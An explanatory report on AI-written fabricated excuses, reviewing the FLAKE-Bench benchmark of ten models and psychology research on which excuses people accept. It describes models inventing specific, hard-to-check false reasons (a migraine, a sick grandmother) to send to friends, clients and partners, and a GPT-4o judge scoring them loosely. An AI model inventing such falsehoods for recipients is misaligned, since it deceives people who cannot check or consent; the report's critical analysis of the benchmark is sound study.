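# Fabricated excuses written by language models: how detail and checkability affect whether they are accepted

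## What is a fabricated excuse, and who is involved?

An excuse is a reason, true or false, that a person gives to reduce their responsibility for letting someone down. In a fabricated excuse, the reason is made up, such as a headache the sender didn't have or a train delay that didn't happen. People have long invented these reasons themselves. Some now ask a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write the message, and the model can supply the reason as well as the wording.

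One idea, from a humorous 2025 benchmark of AI-written excuses, is that a good excuse makes a specific claim that is hard to check. Testing this idea requires separating a few properties that people tend to treat as one when they call an excuse "good".

### Three ways to cancel a dinner

Suppose a user asks a model to cancel tonight's dinner with a friend. The model might write any of these:

- Vague: "So sorry, something came up and I can't make dinner tonight."
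- Migraine: "So sorry, I've had a migraine since noon and I can't make dinner tonight."
- Train: "So sorry, they've cancelled the 5:40 to Brighton and I can't make dinner tonight."

Specificity is how much concrete detail a claim gives about who, what, when and where. The vague message has almost none. The migraine message gives a complaint and a starting time, and the train message gives a departure time and a destination. Researchers who study lying count details in much the same way. *Verbal Lie Detection* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called reality monitoring, in which analysts look for details of what a speaker saw, heard or felt, and of place and time.

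A verifiable detail is one that the recipient could check against a witness, a record or other evidence. The friend can look up the 5:40 on a phone in under a minute. An unverifiable detail is just as concrete, but the recipient has no practical or polite way to check it. Nobody else can feel the migraine, and it would be rude for a friend to demand a doctor's note. French, Smith and colleagues found in *Is This How We (All) Do It?* (2015) that American texters lied about feelings and intentions that only they could know, and also about matters such as money troubles, which a recipient could in principle look into but which it would be rude to investigate.

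Whether a detail can be checked depends on who receives it. A flatmate can see whether the sender is lying in a dark room. If the dinner friend knows someone who sat beside the sender in a meeting at two o'clock, "since noon" was a risky detail to add. In *Butler Lies From Both Sides* (2013), Reynolds, Smith and colleagues had pairs of student friends judge each other's texts. One student had blamed schoolwork for her slow replies. Her friend was irritated because the student had later told her about two leisurely lunches with other people.

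Plausibility is how well a claim fits what the recipient already knows about the world and the sender. A migraine is more plausible from someone who gets them. *Everyone Has to Do It* (Birnholtz, Reynolds and colleagues, 2013) reports an interview with a student, Carly, whose younger brother put her off by texting her at ten o'clock on a Friday night that he was in class. The claim was so implausible that she didn't need to check it. An excuse can also be implausible even when it is specific and hard to check. Amnesia since noon is as specific as a migraine and about as hard to check over text, but few friends would believe it.

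A fabricated excuse can be partly true. Marie, another of the students, told people she could not go out because she was doing laundry. She did have about two hours of laundry, but she made it last the whole day because she wanted a night in. Vrij and colleagues note that liars more often tell largely true stories than entirely made-up ones.

### Excuses and justifications

Sociologists use the word "excuse" more narrowly. *Cooperative Accounts* (Poulson, Carter and Crowley, 2017) draws on Scott and Lyman's 1968 distinction between two kinds of explanation for bad or unexpected behaviour. Someone giving an excuse admits that the act was unwelcome but denies some or all of the responsibility for it, while someone giving a justification accepts responsibility but denies that the act was wrong. The migraine and the cancelled train are excuses in this sense, since the sender would have come if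 they could. "My sister's husband has just walked out and I'm staying with her" is a justification, because the sender chose to miss dinner and thinks the choice was right.

In practice, people move between an excuse and a justification within a few sentences. Poulson and colleagues recount how a game warden stopped a hunter who had not put the required tag on a deer. The warden told him that tagging was the first thing he had to remember, which gave him the excuse of forgetting. The hunter used it, then added that he had been hurrying to get the deer out of the heat so the meat would not go to waste, which is closer to a justification. From here on, this report uses "excuse" for both, except where the difference matters.

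### What the user, the model and the recipient know

An ordinary excuse involves two people, one who knows the real reason and one who does not. A language model that writes the excuse is a third party, and it may have less information about what happened than either person.

The user knows whether their head hurts and why they want to stay home. The recipient knows the friendship, including how often the user has cancelled before, and may know something about the user's day. The model has the user's request, a broad familiarity with how people write such messages, and possibly information from whatever the user has connected to it, such as a calendar. This information does not normally settle whether the reason is true. If the user types "tell Sam I have a migraine", the model receives the same words whether the migraine is real or not. If the user types only "get me out of dinner tonight",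 the model can give a migraine as the reason without knowing anything about the user's head, because migraines are a common and fitting excuse in such messages. The reason might turn out to be true by luck, but only the user can tell, and the user vouches for it by sending the message.

The model also has little basis for judging what the recipient knows. Reynolds and colleagues point out that even human senders struggle to keep track of this, such as whether a friend has seen a post that shows their location. A model that picks the train message usually doesn't know whether Sam takes the same line home.

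People also suggest explanations for each other's behaviour, as the warden did. Poulson and colleagues call this a projected account. They cite research on traffic stops in which drivers were likely to offer a justification when the officer remarked that they looked to be in a hurry to get somewhere important. A model's draft is only partly similar. The officer and the warden were themselves owed an explanation, so by suggesting one they hinted at what they might tolerate. A model cannot give that hint on Sam's behalf, and Sam may not know that a model was involved.

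### Accepting an excuse without believing it

Acceptance means that the recipient lets the excuse stand without challenge or penalty, whether or not they believe it. Acceptance and belief often differ. Dana, one of the 47 students Birnholtz and colleagues interviewed, was heading into an argument with her boyfriend by text when he said he was going to bed, well before his usual bedtime. She concluded that he wanted to avoid a fight, and she let the excuse stand.

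Birnholtz and colleagues explain this with an invented exchange in which Alice tells Bob that she would love to keep talking but has to go to lunch. Bob can agree to talk later, bargain for five more minutes, or object that she had said she was skipping lunch. If he agrees, he accepts that the conversation is ending, and he need not decide whether she is really going to lunch. The sociologist Erving Goffman had earlier called this a "working acceptance", as opposed to a real one, in which people temporarily act as if they agree with judgements they do not share so that the encounter can go on.

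People can doubt a true excuse and still accept it. In the study by Reynolds and colleagues, a student apologised for not having her phone with her and marked the message as honest. Her friend suspected that the student had read the text and forgotten to answer, but said she would not feel bad at all if so.

Acceptance has limits, and the students said it depended heavily on what they thought the sender intended. Paul, another interviewee, believed his school friends' polite reasons for not meeting him until so many had piled up over a summer that he understood his friends were dropping him. Belief does not guarantee acceptance either, since Sam may fully believe in the migraine and still stop inviting someone who cancels every time. These interviews are recollections from undergraduates, so they are good evidence that people knowingly let excuses pass and why they do, but poor evidence of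 how often.

The distinction between believing an excuse and accepting it matters when reading research on lying, because most experiments measure belief by asking people whether a statement is true. A person who makes up an excuse to cancel dinner mainly needs it to be accepted, which is often easier than getting it believed.

### Truth bias

Truth bias is people's tendency to assume that what they are told is true. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who had to tell lies from truths with no training or special aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. They correctly classified 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies, so they believed more than half of the lies. With equal numbers of truths and lies, they would have called 57% of all statements true. Reading a statement instead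 of watching someone make it does not seem to help much. *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026) found the same lean towards belief whether people saw a video, heard a recording or read a transcript.

The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that this presumption of honesty is sensible because most of what people say to each other is honest, even though it lets an occasional lie succeed. He says people drop the presumption when something prompts them to, such as a contradiction, for example when a supposedly cancelled train turns out to have left on time.

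Besides having a truth bias, people are reluctant to accuse others of lying. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) showed 510 people one short written statement each about somebody's weekend plans. They told the readers that half the statements were false and offered them a bonus for a correct verdict, but an accusation put the writer's bonus at risk. Only 19% of the readers called the statement a lie. The experiment cannot show how many of the others believed the statement and how many preferred not to accuse a stranger. The recipient of a real excuse has more to lose, because a false accusation could end a friendship.

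### How common small lies about availability are

Fabricated excuses like the dinner one are among many kinds of minor lie. In *Lying in Everyday Life*, DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues (1996) asked 77 students and 70 community members to record every lie they told for a week. The students averaged about two lies a day and the community members about one, but individuals varied widely. One student recorded 46 lies in the week, while six community members recorded none. In both groups, around 27% of the lies were about what the person was doing, had done or planned to do, or where they were. Another 10 to 11% were false explanations for their behaviour. Participants rated their lies as not very serious, about 3 on a scale from 1 to 9, and said they would tell more than 70% of them again.

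In 2009 Hancock, Birnholtz and colleagues coined the term "butler lie" for the availability lie, which lets a person politely avoid, begin or end an interaction, much as a butler once told callers that the master was not at home. They had 50 instant messaging users rate the honesty of each message as they sent it. About a tenth of the messages were lies, and about a fifth of those were butler lies, or roughly one message in fifty.

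Lies are much more common in messages about availability, meaning those that start, end or arrange contact. Reynolds and colleagues collected 2,341 texts from 82 pairs of students, nearly all of them friends. Senders admitted to deception in an average of 27% of their availability messages, against 6% of their other messages. Recipients suspected deception in only about 10% of the availability messages. They showed this truth bias even though they knew the senders well and the researchers had just asked them to look for lies.

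French and colleagues looked beyond students and gave 201 American adults a texting app that asked, each time they pressed send, whether the message was deceptive. Over seven days the participants sent 12,587 messages, of which 401 (about 3%) were butler lies. All of these counts rely on people admitting their lies, so the true rates may be higher. French and colleagues also asked what kept each butler lie from being obviously false. The most common answer, at 45%, was private information such as feelings and intentions, which would include the migraine. Other answers included what the sender was doing (26%), the timing of events (15%), the sender's location (5%), and phone or network failures (4%).

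## What did a benchmark of AI-written excuses find?

The idea that a good excuse is specific and hard to check comes from FLAKE-Bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) that Twm Stone and Anna Soligo published in April 2025. FLAKE stands for "Fabricating Legitimate Alibis Kindly and Effectively". Their paper, *An LLM's Apology*, appeared at SIGBOVIK, a humorous conference run by the Association for Computational Heresy. The conference volume, *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2025*, contains every paper submitted, and the organisers joke that a team of squirrels reviewed them.

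Stone and Soligo also joke a good deal, but they ran a real experiment. They tested ten models and released the situations, the code and the full scores, so readers can examine the result as they would one from a serious paper.

### The situations and the instructions

The benchmark has 250 situations, most of which Stone wrote by hand. They fall into five categories of 50:

- professional commitments to outsiders, such as client meetings and speaking engagements
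- professional commitments to colleagues, such as team meetings and training
- social plans with one person
- social plans with a group
- romantic plans

Each situation has an event, an outcome the user wants, and some context. In one, the user has agreed to judge an event at an athletics competition for ducks. The user wants the organisers to find another judge, and the context is that the user is devastated to miss it because they love ducks so much. The model writing the excuse received all three and had to use the context.

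The duck lover gives no reason for pulling out, so the model had to invent one. In other situations, the user gives a true reason. One user says they are terrible at massages and wants their partner to go to a couple's massage alone. Another wants to replace a first date at an axe-throwing bar because they are uncoordinated and would probably injure the other person. A model could pass these reasons on, perhaps more tactfully, so some of the messages in FLAKE-Bench may be true excuses. Stone and Soligo did not count how many.

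Every model got the same instructions to act as a personal assistant and write a cancellation message with an excuse that was "effective, specific, believable, difficult to verify as false, and kind". The instructions also ruled out placeholders for the user to fill in, such as "name" in brackets.

The ten models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1, o1-mini and o3-mini; Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3, Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7; and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. All date from 2024 or early 2025.

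### How the judge scored each message

Stone and Soligo used GPT-4o, one of the ten models they tested, as a model judge, which is a language model that scores model output. They gave it the event, the desired outcome and the finished message, but not the context. It gave each message three percentage scores: efficacy, for how well the excuse would get the user out of the commitment; kindness, for how considerate it was; and humanity, for how much it sounded like a person's own writing.

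They told the judge to be strict, starting each score at 40% and going higher only if the message exceeded expectations. Efficacy scores above 70% were to be rare and reserved for clear, legitimate excuses with "specific, verifiable details", while a generic excuse could score at most 40%. A kindness score of 70% required real remorse, an offer of alternatives and some understanding of the inconvenience, and a message with no clear apology could score at most 40%. The humanity score had to be below 50% if the judge suspected that an AI had written the message, and below 20% if the message contained a leftover placeholder.

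The overall score for a message is the geometric mean of the three, which means multiplying them together and taking the cube root. Take the vague dinner message from the previous section, in which something has "come up". Suppose it got 40% for efficacy, the most that a generic excuse could get, and 70% for both kindness and humanity:

(0.40 × 0.70 × 0.70)^(1/3) = 0.196^(1/3) ≈ 0.58

The ordinary average of the same scores is 0.60. The difference grows when one score is very low. If efficacy and kindness were both 70% but humanity only 20%, the geometric mean would be 0.46 and the ordinary average 0.53. Stone and Soligo used the geometric mean so that a message that failed badly in one respect could not make up for it in the others. They then took ordinary averages, first over the situations in each category and then over the five categories.

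### The scores

Claude Sonnet 3.7 came top with 0.710 and o1-mini came last with 0.454.

| Model | Efficacy | Humanity | Kindness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.686 | 0.738 | 0.717 | 0.710 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.672 | 0.741 | 0.714 | 0.705 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.664 | 0.695 | 0.690 | 0.676 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.571 | 0.665 | 0.637 | 0.618 |
| o1 | 0.535 | 0.641 | 0.583 | 0.581 |
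| DeepSeek V3 | 0.506 | 0.656 | 0.583 | 0.574 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 0.498 | 0.628 | 0.629 | 0.573 |
| GPT-4o | 0.475 | 0.569 | 0.598 | 0.541 |
| o3-mini | 0.464 | 0.584 | 0.533 | 0.520 |
| o1-mini | 0.400 | 0.515 | 0.470 | 0.454 |

The large gaps between models look reliable, at least as a measure of this judge's preferences, because the top three models beat the other seven in all five categories and o1-mini came last in all five. The small gaps probably mean little. For example, Sonnet 3.5 beat Sonnet 3.7 on romantic plans and one-to-one social plans but lost in the other three categories. The figures come from a single run with no margins of error, although Stone and Soligo say the results were reasonably consistent when they retested some of the models.

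Newer models beat older ones in the same family. Haiku 3.5 beat Haiku 3, and o3-mini beat o1-mini. Price did not reliably predict scores across developers. The most expensive model, o1, cost $60 per million output tokens (word fragments) but scored well below Haiku 3.5, which cost $4.

Eight of the ten models did best on group social plans, and seven did worst on professional commitments to outsiders. The detailed scores suggest that the professional messages lost points mainly for style. All ten models got their lowest humanity score in that category, but the reasons they gave often scored well. Sonnet 3.7, for example, averaged 0.710 for efficacy there, almost as high as its best. Because the judge was looking for "overly formal language", it may have penalized formality that is normal in business emails.

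### What the better excuses looked like

Stone and Soligo noticed that the higher-scoring models tended to give highly specific reasons that the recipient would find hard to verify. One excuse they cite is that the user has woken up with a migraine and a doctor has advised them to avoid sunlight. Another is that the user's manager has asked them to stay late to finish some work.

Lower-scoring models often wrote excuses that were very vague, confusing or easy to disprove. One message mentioned only "unexpected personal matters". Another referred to the user in the plural. o1-mini wrote apologies for "an unexpected family obligation" in almost the same words across a wide range of situations. One model wrote a message to a fiancée saying that the user's grandmother was seriously ill.

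Stone and Soligo list the grandmother excuse among the failures, but a client would find the same excuse hard to check, because they probably don't know the family and could not decently ask for proof. A fiancée may well have the grandmother's phone number. She might want to visit or send flowers, and she would expect news over the following weeks. Even if she asked nothing, she might see the grandmother in good health at the wedding.

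How easy it is to check the excuse about the manager also depends on who receives it. A friend outside the company would struggle to check it, but a colleague could ask the manager. So nobody can tell which of these excuses are checkable from the messages alone.

Some other examples show that being specific and hard to check is not enough. One user wanted a cosy night in with their partner, but a model told the partner that the user had to work late. This is much the same excuse as the one about the manager, but here it defeated the purpose of the message. Sonnet 3.7, the top scorer, postponed a photoshoot with a pet rock, saying that the rock had been showing signs of stress and froze whenever the camera came out. The excuse is detailed and no recipient could disprove it, but it isn't plausible.

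The better messages also apologised directly and offered alternatives that suited what the user wanted, whereas the weaker ones often lacked compassion or gave an excuse out of proportion to the occasion. One model turned away the Nuclear Safety Commission on the grounds that the company had decided it was doing everything correctly and did not need an inspection. Any of these differences could have affected the scores, and Stone and Soligo did not try to separate their effects from that of a specific, uncheckable reason.

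### Why the scores do not test the idea

Stone and Soligo asked all ten models for excuses that were specific and hard to disprove. The models that did this most consistently were following their instructions, as stronger models generally do better than weaker ones, so the result doesn't show that they had worked out what makes an excuse succeed. Without the request, the same models might have written something quite different. It would have been useful to compare these results with a run that left out the request or asked for vague excuses, but Stone and Soligo did neither.

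The scoring instructions also favoured specific excuses by capping a generic excuse's efficacy score at 40%, however well it might have worked on a real recipient. If the judge applied the cap, a model as kind and human-sounding as Sonnet 3.7 but always vague would have an overall score of at most (0.40 × 0.717 × 0.738)^(1/3), or about 0.60. That would put it in fourth place, whereas Sonnet 3.7 came first. o1-mini, which repeatedly cited a family obligation, had an average efficacy score of exactly 0.400. This is what one would expect if the judge applied the cap to a model that kept writing generic excuses, though it may be a coincidence.

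The models rank in the same order on efficacy as on overall score, but not on kindness or humanity. The link between higher scores and more specific excuses therefore shows little more than that the judge followed its instructions.

The two sets of instructions conflict on checkability. The models had to write excuses that were hard to verify as false, while the judge had to reserve its highest efficacy scores for excuses with verifiable details. A true excuse can satisfy both. If the 5:40 to Brighton really is cancelled, the friend can look it up and will find nothing wrong. Checking can only hurt a fabricated excuse, and verifiable details make the fabrication easier to expose.

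Stone and Soligo report that hard-to-verify reasons were typical of the high scorers, although the judge, GPT-4o, should have marked the migraine down under its instructions for having nothing to verify. GPT-4o may have rewarded the detail and given little weight to whether anyone could check it, or it may have counted the mention of a doctor as verifiable, even though a friend cannot ring the surgery and ask. It certainly did not follow its instructions exactly, because efficacy scores above 70% were supposed to be rare and Sonnet 3.7 averaged more than that in two categories. The published scores don't show which explanation is right. They give no support to the claim that being hard to check helps an excuse, and little to the opposite claim.

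Stone and Soligo acknowledge that the idea might fail for low-stakes plans with one other person. They say people find it acceptable to be vague and brief about such plans, and that the judge usually made no allowance for this. "Can't make coffee today, sorry, next week?" might be the best message to send a friend, but it would score badly for efficacy under the scoring instructions because it gives no reason.

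Their observation about specific, hard-to-verify reasons is also an impression. They did not have readers label each excuse for how specific it was and how easily its recipient could check it. Such labels would have let them compare specific excuses with vague ones from the same model, or checkable reasons with uncheckable ones in the same situation. The paper instead offers a handful of examples, which the authors chose knowing how the models had scored.

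The benchmark did not measure the effect of detail directly, but it did report on length. Longer excuses tended to score slightly higher, though length did not predict scores among the top half of the models. Detail takes up words, so if more of it always helped, one might expect a stronger link. But apologies and offers to reschedule also take up words, and the judge rewarded those under kindness. The weak link is therefore only a small reason to doubt that adding detail keeps improving an excuse, and it doesn't show whether the detail should be checkable.

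No human recipient took part either. The judge assessed each message as a "highly critical evaluator", with the message already identified as an excuse. A friend reading a text about dinner usually has a truth bias, but can also reply, remember the last three cancellations, or run into the user in town that evening. Stone and Soligo suggest follow-up tests in which a model has to defend its excuse or resist pressure to turn up after all. The current benchmark ends with the first message, so it doesn't measure whether recipients accept the excuse. A later section covers controlled tests of AI-written accounts on human readers.

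### Mistakes by the judge

GPT-4o also made errors that most human recipients would not. It often rated messages with unfilled placeholders as sincere and compelling, including one offering condolences on a death with blanks where the friend's name and the date should have been. Stone and Soligo could not reliably stop this by changing the instructions, so they used a program to search the messages for placeholders and corrected the grades afterwards, which caught all the cases they found.

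Refusals caused a similar problem. Some messages said that the request was inappropriate and that the writer could not help with it, then suggested an alternative. A recipient would know at once that a chatbot had written this, but GPT-4o was unlikely to notice unless the message opened with something like "As a large language model". This affects the total, since humanity is one of its three component scores. It also casts doubt on the efficacy scores, because a judge that overlooks a refusal may be reacting more to an apologetic tone than to how the message would affect the recipient.

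Stone and Soligo chose GPT-4o because, on their reading, *EmoBench* (Sabour, Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that it does much better than other models on tasks that need emotional intelligence. *EmoBench* cannot have tested the version they used, which was released later, in November 2024. It also measures a different skill. According to *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning* (2026), a model taking *EmoBench* reads short scenarios and has to infer what someone is feeling and why. A model could correctly infer that Sam will be disappointed about dinner without being able to predict whether Sam will challenge the excuse.

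A model judge may also favour its own writing. Stone and Soligo addressed this by noting that GPT-4o placed itself eighth out of ten. That rules out an overwhelming bias but not a smaller one, since a different judge might have placed GPT-4o even lower. Testing the same messages with a second judge would have helped to settle this and shown how much of Anthropic's lead depended on using GPT-4o as the judge.

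The choice of situations also limits the results. Stone and Soligo say that the situations reflect Stone's own hobbies and experiences, and some, such as getting out of judging ducks, are uncommon. Content filters blocked others. GPT-4o refused to grade plans it classed as immoral or illegal, such as those involving an affair, where people might have strong reasons to want an uncheckable excuse. Running o1-mini required removing four more situations, including the couple's massage and the axe-throwing date, but that is too few to explain its last place.

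### Retired models and a possible rerun

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of FLAKE-Bench on newer models, so its scores don't show how well current models write excuses. Nobody can now fully repeat the original run through the developers' own services, either. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists all four of the benchmark's Claude models as retired, so requests to them on the company's own platforms now fail. Anthropic retired Sonnet 3.5 in October 2025, Sonnet 3.7 and Haiku 3.5 in February 2026, and Haiku 3 in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company notified developers in April 2025, only weeks after the benchmark appeared, that it would remove o1-mini.

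The situations and code are still public, so newer models would be easy to run, but using the same instructions and judge would only update the ranking. To test whether uncheckable detail helps, researchers would have to give each recipient one of several excuses for the same cancellation, such as the vague message, the migraine or the train. They would keep the apology and the offer to reschedule identical and make the reasons about equally plausible. They would also need to establish what each recipient could check and record whether that person let the excuse stand. FLAKE-Bench shows that by early 2025 several models could produce specific, hard-to-check excuses on request, and that GPT-4o scored those models' messages highly. Finding out whether such an excuse works better on Sam than "something came up" requires studying people, and psychologists were studying how people respond to excuses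 long before language models could write them.

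## Which reasons do people accept?

A cancelled dinner is unwelcome and usually unexpected. People tend to look for a cause when an event is both, according to Weiner (2018), a psychologist who works on attribution theory, the study of how people explain events. Sam will wonder why dinner is off, and an excuse provides an answer before Sam settles on a less flattering one. The excuse has to give the right kind of cause before its details matter.

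### Causes the sender could not control

Weiner sorts causes by three properties. Locus is whether the cause lies inside or outside the person. Stability is whether it lasts. Controllability is whether the person could have done otherwise. These are matters of degree and people can disagree about them, but some reasons for missing dinner are fairly easy to place:

| Reason | Locus | Stability | Could the sender have prevented it? |
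|---|---|---|---|
| The train was cancelled | Outside | Temporary | No |
| I have a migraine | Inside | Temporary | No |
| I felt like staying in | Inside | Temporary | Yes |
| I don't enjoy your company | Inside | Lasting | Probably not |

Controllability has the clearest link to blame. If Sam thinks the sender could have come, Sam will hold them responsible and feel angry. If the sender had no choice, Sam is more likely to feel sympathy. These feelings affect whether Sam wants to help or punish the sender. Mroz and Allen (2017), in *An experimental investigation of the interpersonal ramifications of lateness to workplace meetings*, cite a pooled analysis of more than 60 studies and 12,000 participants that supports this sequence. Anger and sympathy explained part of the link between how responsible someone seemed and whether others responded with help or aggression.

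On this account, the safest reasons are external, uncontrollable and temporary, like a cancelled train. People keep quiet about reasons that are internal and controllable, like wanting a night in. The migraine example suggests that control matters more than whether the cause is internal or external, since a migraine is internal but the sender doesn't choose it.

Stability affects what the recipient expects next. In Weiner's example, someone turned down for a date can still hope if the other person has the flu, but not if the other person has got married. Similarly, a migraine lets Sam suggest next week instead. "I don't enjoy your company" may be just as far beyond the sender's control, but it would be a terrible excuse because it will still be true next week.

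### Experiments with late and absent students

Juvonen and Weiner (1993), in *An Attributional Analysis of Students' Interactions*, describe a 1987 experiment by Weiner and three colleagues. College students were waiting to start what they thought was a study of first impressions. The other participant, who was secretly working for the researchers, arrived 15 minutes late. The latecomer either said that a professor's exam had run well over time, said that they had been talking to friends they ran into in the hall, or gave no reason. The students then rated how irritated they felt, how dependable and friendly the latecomer seemed, and whether they would help the person or want to meet them again. They rated latecomers who blamed the exam more favorably than those who said they had been talking to friends or gave no reason.

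The researchers had scripted both reasons, so the students were responding to fabricated excuses. Bumping into friends in the hall is about as specific as an exam that ran over, and a student in a waiting room could not easily check either. The difference in ratings therefore probably came from how much control the latecomer seemed to have, rather than from detail or checkability. But the latecomer was a stranger, so the students had no earlier excuses to compare this one with.

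A 1980 study by Weiner is harder to interpret. He asked college students whether they would lend their notes to a classmate who had missed a class. They were more sympathetic, and more willing to lend the notes, if the classmate had eye problems than if the classmate had gone to the beach. But to make the eye problems more believable, Weiner described the classmate as wearing an eye patch, so the study can't show how well that reason would have worked without visible evidence.

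In 1985 Weiner and Handel told children stories about broken promises, such as not going to a friend's house to finish a school project. They gave the children eight possible reasons, four controllable (such as "You didn't feel like going") and four uncontrollable (such as a flat bicycle tyre on the way). Even children aged five to seven expected the controllable reasons to make the friend angrier, and said they were more likely to keep those reasons to themselves.

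The best reason can also depend on who hears it. Juvonen and Murdock asked adolescents how they would explain failing an important exam. The students wanted their parents and teachers to think they lacked ability, which they could not help. They were willing to tell popular classmates that they had not studied, although this was within their control. Juvonen and Weiner suggest that not caring about school might appeal to other teenagers, or that failing without studying looks less stupid than failing after trying hard. Either way, a reason that reduces blame can make the sender look worse in another way that matters more to some recipients.

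An excuse can also reduce the penalty without changing how responsible the person seems. In *The Effects of Mitigating Circumstances on Attributions of Responsibility* (Huff, 1983), people watched a video about a man who had shot several students and whose excuse was coercion, insanity or drugs. None of these excuses changed how legally or morally responsible viewers thought he was, but those who heard he had been coerced thought a conviction less likely and recommended a lighter sentence. Those who heard he was insane thought him the most likely to do something similar again. Murder is far more serious than missing a dinner, but these results fit the distinction between what people believe about an excuse and what they do about it.

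### Lack of money and lack of time

People often turn down invitations by saying they don't have the time or the money. Donnelly, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Resource Scarcity and Interpersonal Connection*, compared the two excuses in six studies and found that citing a lack of time damaged the relationship more.

In the first study that Donnelly and Whillans describe in *How to decline an invitation without hurting a relationship*, 207 people recalled an acquaintance who had declined to do something with them for lack of either time or money. They rated how close they felt to the acquaintance, and how much they trusted that person, before and after hearing the excuse. Participants felt less close and less trusting after a time excuse than after a money excuse, and considered the time excuse less valid.

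In the second study, 132 engaged people who were planning a wedding reported how many guests had declined and whether those guests had blamed time or money. Again, they felt less closeness and trust toward guests who cited time than toward those who cited money. They also thought their guests had less control over money than over time, and Donnelly and colleagues favour this difference as the explanation for the whole pattern. People have some say in how they spend an evening, so "I don't have time" can sound like "I'd rather do something else".

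The wedding study has the advantage of real guests and invitations, but the researchers did not decide which guest gave which excuse. People may be more willing to tell a close friend that they are short of money, so closeness may have led to the excuse rather than resulted from it. The scenario studies are more helpful here because the researchers set the reason themselves. They found similar results when someone turned down dinner, drinks or a comedy show.

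Time excuses worked better when they made the lack of time seem outside the person's control, for example by mentioning a tight deadline at work. The extra information makes declining sound like an obligation rather than a preference. Detail alone would presumably not have this effect. "I can't come because I have yoga at six and drinks at eight" is more specific than "I'm busy", but it makes it more obvious that the person is choosing not to come. The next section covers whether detail also makes an excuse more believable.

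One weakness of money excuses is that the other person may offer a way around them. In one of the experiments, some people whose friends said they could not afford an outing were willing to pay for them or suggest something cheaper. A friend who really is short of money may welcome this, but one who made up the reason now has to accept the offer or find another excuse. Senders also seem to misjudge the choice between citing time and citing money, as Donnelly and colleagues found that people did not predict the harm done by citing a lack of time.

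### The size of the let-down

Mroz and Allen tested how the reason for lateness and its seriousness affect reactions at work. Participants read one of eight descriptions of someone arriving either 5 or 15 minutes late to an important or unimportant meeting, for a reason either within or outside the person's control. A reason within the person's control led to more anger and more willingness to punish, while one outside it led to sympathy and more willingness to help. The researchers got the same results when they surveyed workers about the last meeting someone had arrived late to.

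The seriousness of the offence also affected reactions, separately from the reason. Weiner's theory doesn't account for this, because it treats an act as either an offence or not. In earlier research by Rogelberg and colleagues, summarised by Mroz and Allen, 50% of people reported a negative reaction when a colleague was one to five minutes late, and 34% were not bothered. When the colleague was six to ten minutes late, 61% reacted negatively and 21% were not bothered. Only 9% in the first case and 11% in the second said their reaction would depend on why the person was late. People may underestimate how much a reason affects them, but many had evidently formed a view before hearing one.

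Levesque (1994), in *Excuses as a method of impression management*, also found that the same excuse was less effective after a more serious offence. Excuses were more effective when people gave them before the offence rather than afterwards. A migraine message at four o'clock is therefore likely to work better than the same message at nine, when Sam has been sitting in the restaurant for an hour. After the offence, it made little difference whether the person volunteered the excuse or waited to be asked.

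These studies only partly support the inference that a bigger let-down needs a stronger reason. They show that people react worse to bigger let-downs and better to uncontrollable reasons, but not how strong a reason has to be for a given let-down, or whether a reason can be too strong. A family emergency might excuse someone from dinner as well as a headache would, but it invites the same follow-up as the sick grandmother in FLAKE-Bench.

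### Seeming honest

A reason can name the right kind of cause and still fail because the recipient thinks it is a lie. Levesque proposed that the features of an excuse affect how honest it seems, which in turn affects how much the recipient blames the sender and how they treat the sender afterwards.

Levesque ran four studies with written scenarios about common social predicaments. In general, whatever changed how honest an excuse seemed also changed the other judgements in the same way. The proposal predicts this, but he called the evidence only suggestive, and it has other possible explanations. Someone who already feels forgiving might rate the excuse as more honest, or a good reason might improve both judgements independently. An experiment to separate these possibilities would need to change how honest an excuse seems while keeping the reason the same.

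Even if Levesque is right, an excuse can work when the recipient isn't sure it is honest. The students in the first section often did not challenge excuses they doubted. Perceived honesty may have more effect on whether recipients stay annoyed than on whether they challenge the excuse.

Levesque also found that unneeded excuses, given to make a good impression, did not make one. A language model that adds a reason to every refusal risks giving excuses like these. If Sam had said "come if you can", a paragraph about a migraine might be worse than "I can't make it, have fun".

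### Repeated excuses

Most of these experiments test a single excuse, but real recipients remember earlier ones. Weiner's idea of stability helps explain why that matters. One migraine is a temporary cause, but after the fifth cancellation in two months, Sam has to infer a lasting one, either that the sender has a chronic illness or that the sender does not want to come. Giving a different reason each time doesn't help, because a run of unrelated bad luck becomes less plausible as it grows.

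The psychologists Barry Schlenker, Beth Pontari and Andrew Christopher argued in a 2001 review that excuses can damage a person's reputation even though each one is meant to protect it. Someone who keeps making them can come to seem dishonest or self-absorbed. Always blaming outside forces also makes a person seem to lack control. People will stop relying on a colleague who apparently can't control whether they meet a deadline.

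A user who asks a model for help with a fifth cancellation may not mention the first four. The model might then write an excuse that would be acceptable only from someone who hadn't already cancelled repeatedly.

### When a strong reason is unnecessary

For small requests, people sometimes accept a reason that explains almost nothing. In an experiment published in 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. When the person had only a few pages, saying that they needed to make copies worked about as well as saying that they were in a rush, and better than giving no reason. When the person had many pages, only saying that they were in a rush helped. Asking a stranger for a favour is different from letting down a friend, but the result suggests that people look more closely at a reason when accepting it inconveniences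 them more.

People who decline invitations also tend to expect a worse reaction than they get. *New psychology study reveals we overestimate the consequences of declining social invitations* (Dolan, 2024) describes five studies by Julian Givi and Colleen Kirk. In the first, 406 people imagined either turning down a friend's invitation to a museum exhibit or having their own invitation turned down. Those who imagined declining expected more anger and disappointment than those who imagined being refused said they would feel. In the second, which used 208 real couples, one partner invited the other to do something such as go to dinner or watch a film, and the researchers told the other partner to decline. The partner who declined again overestimated how badly the other would react, however long the couple had been together, according to the British Psychological Society.

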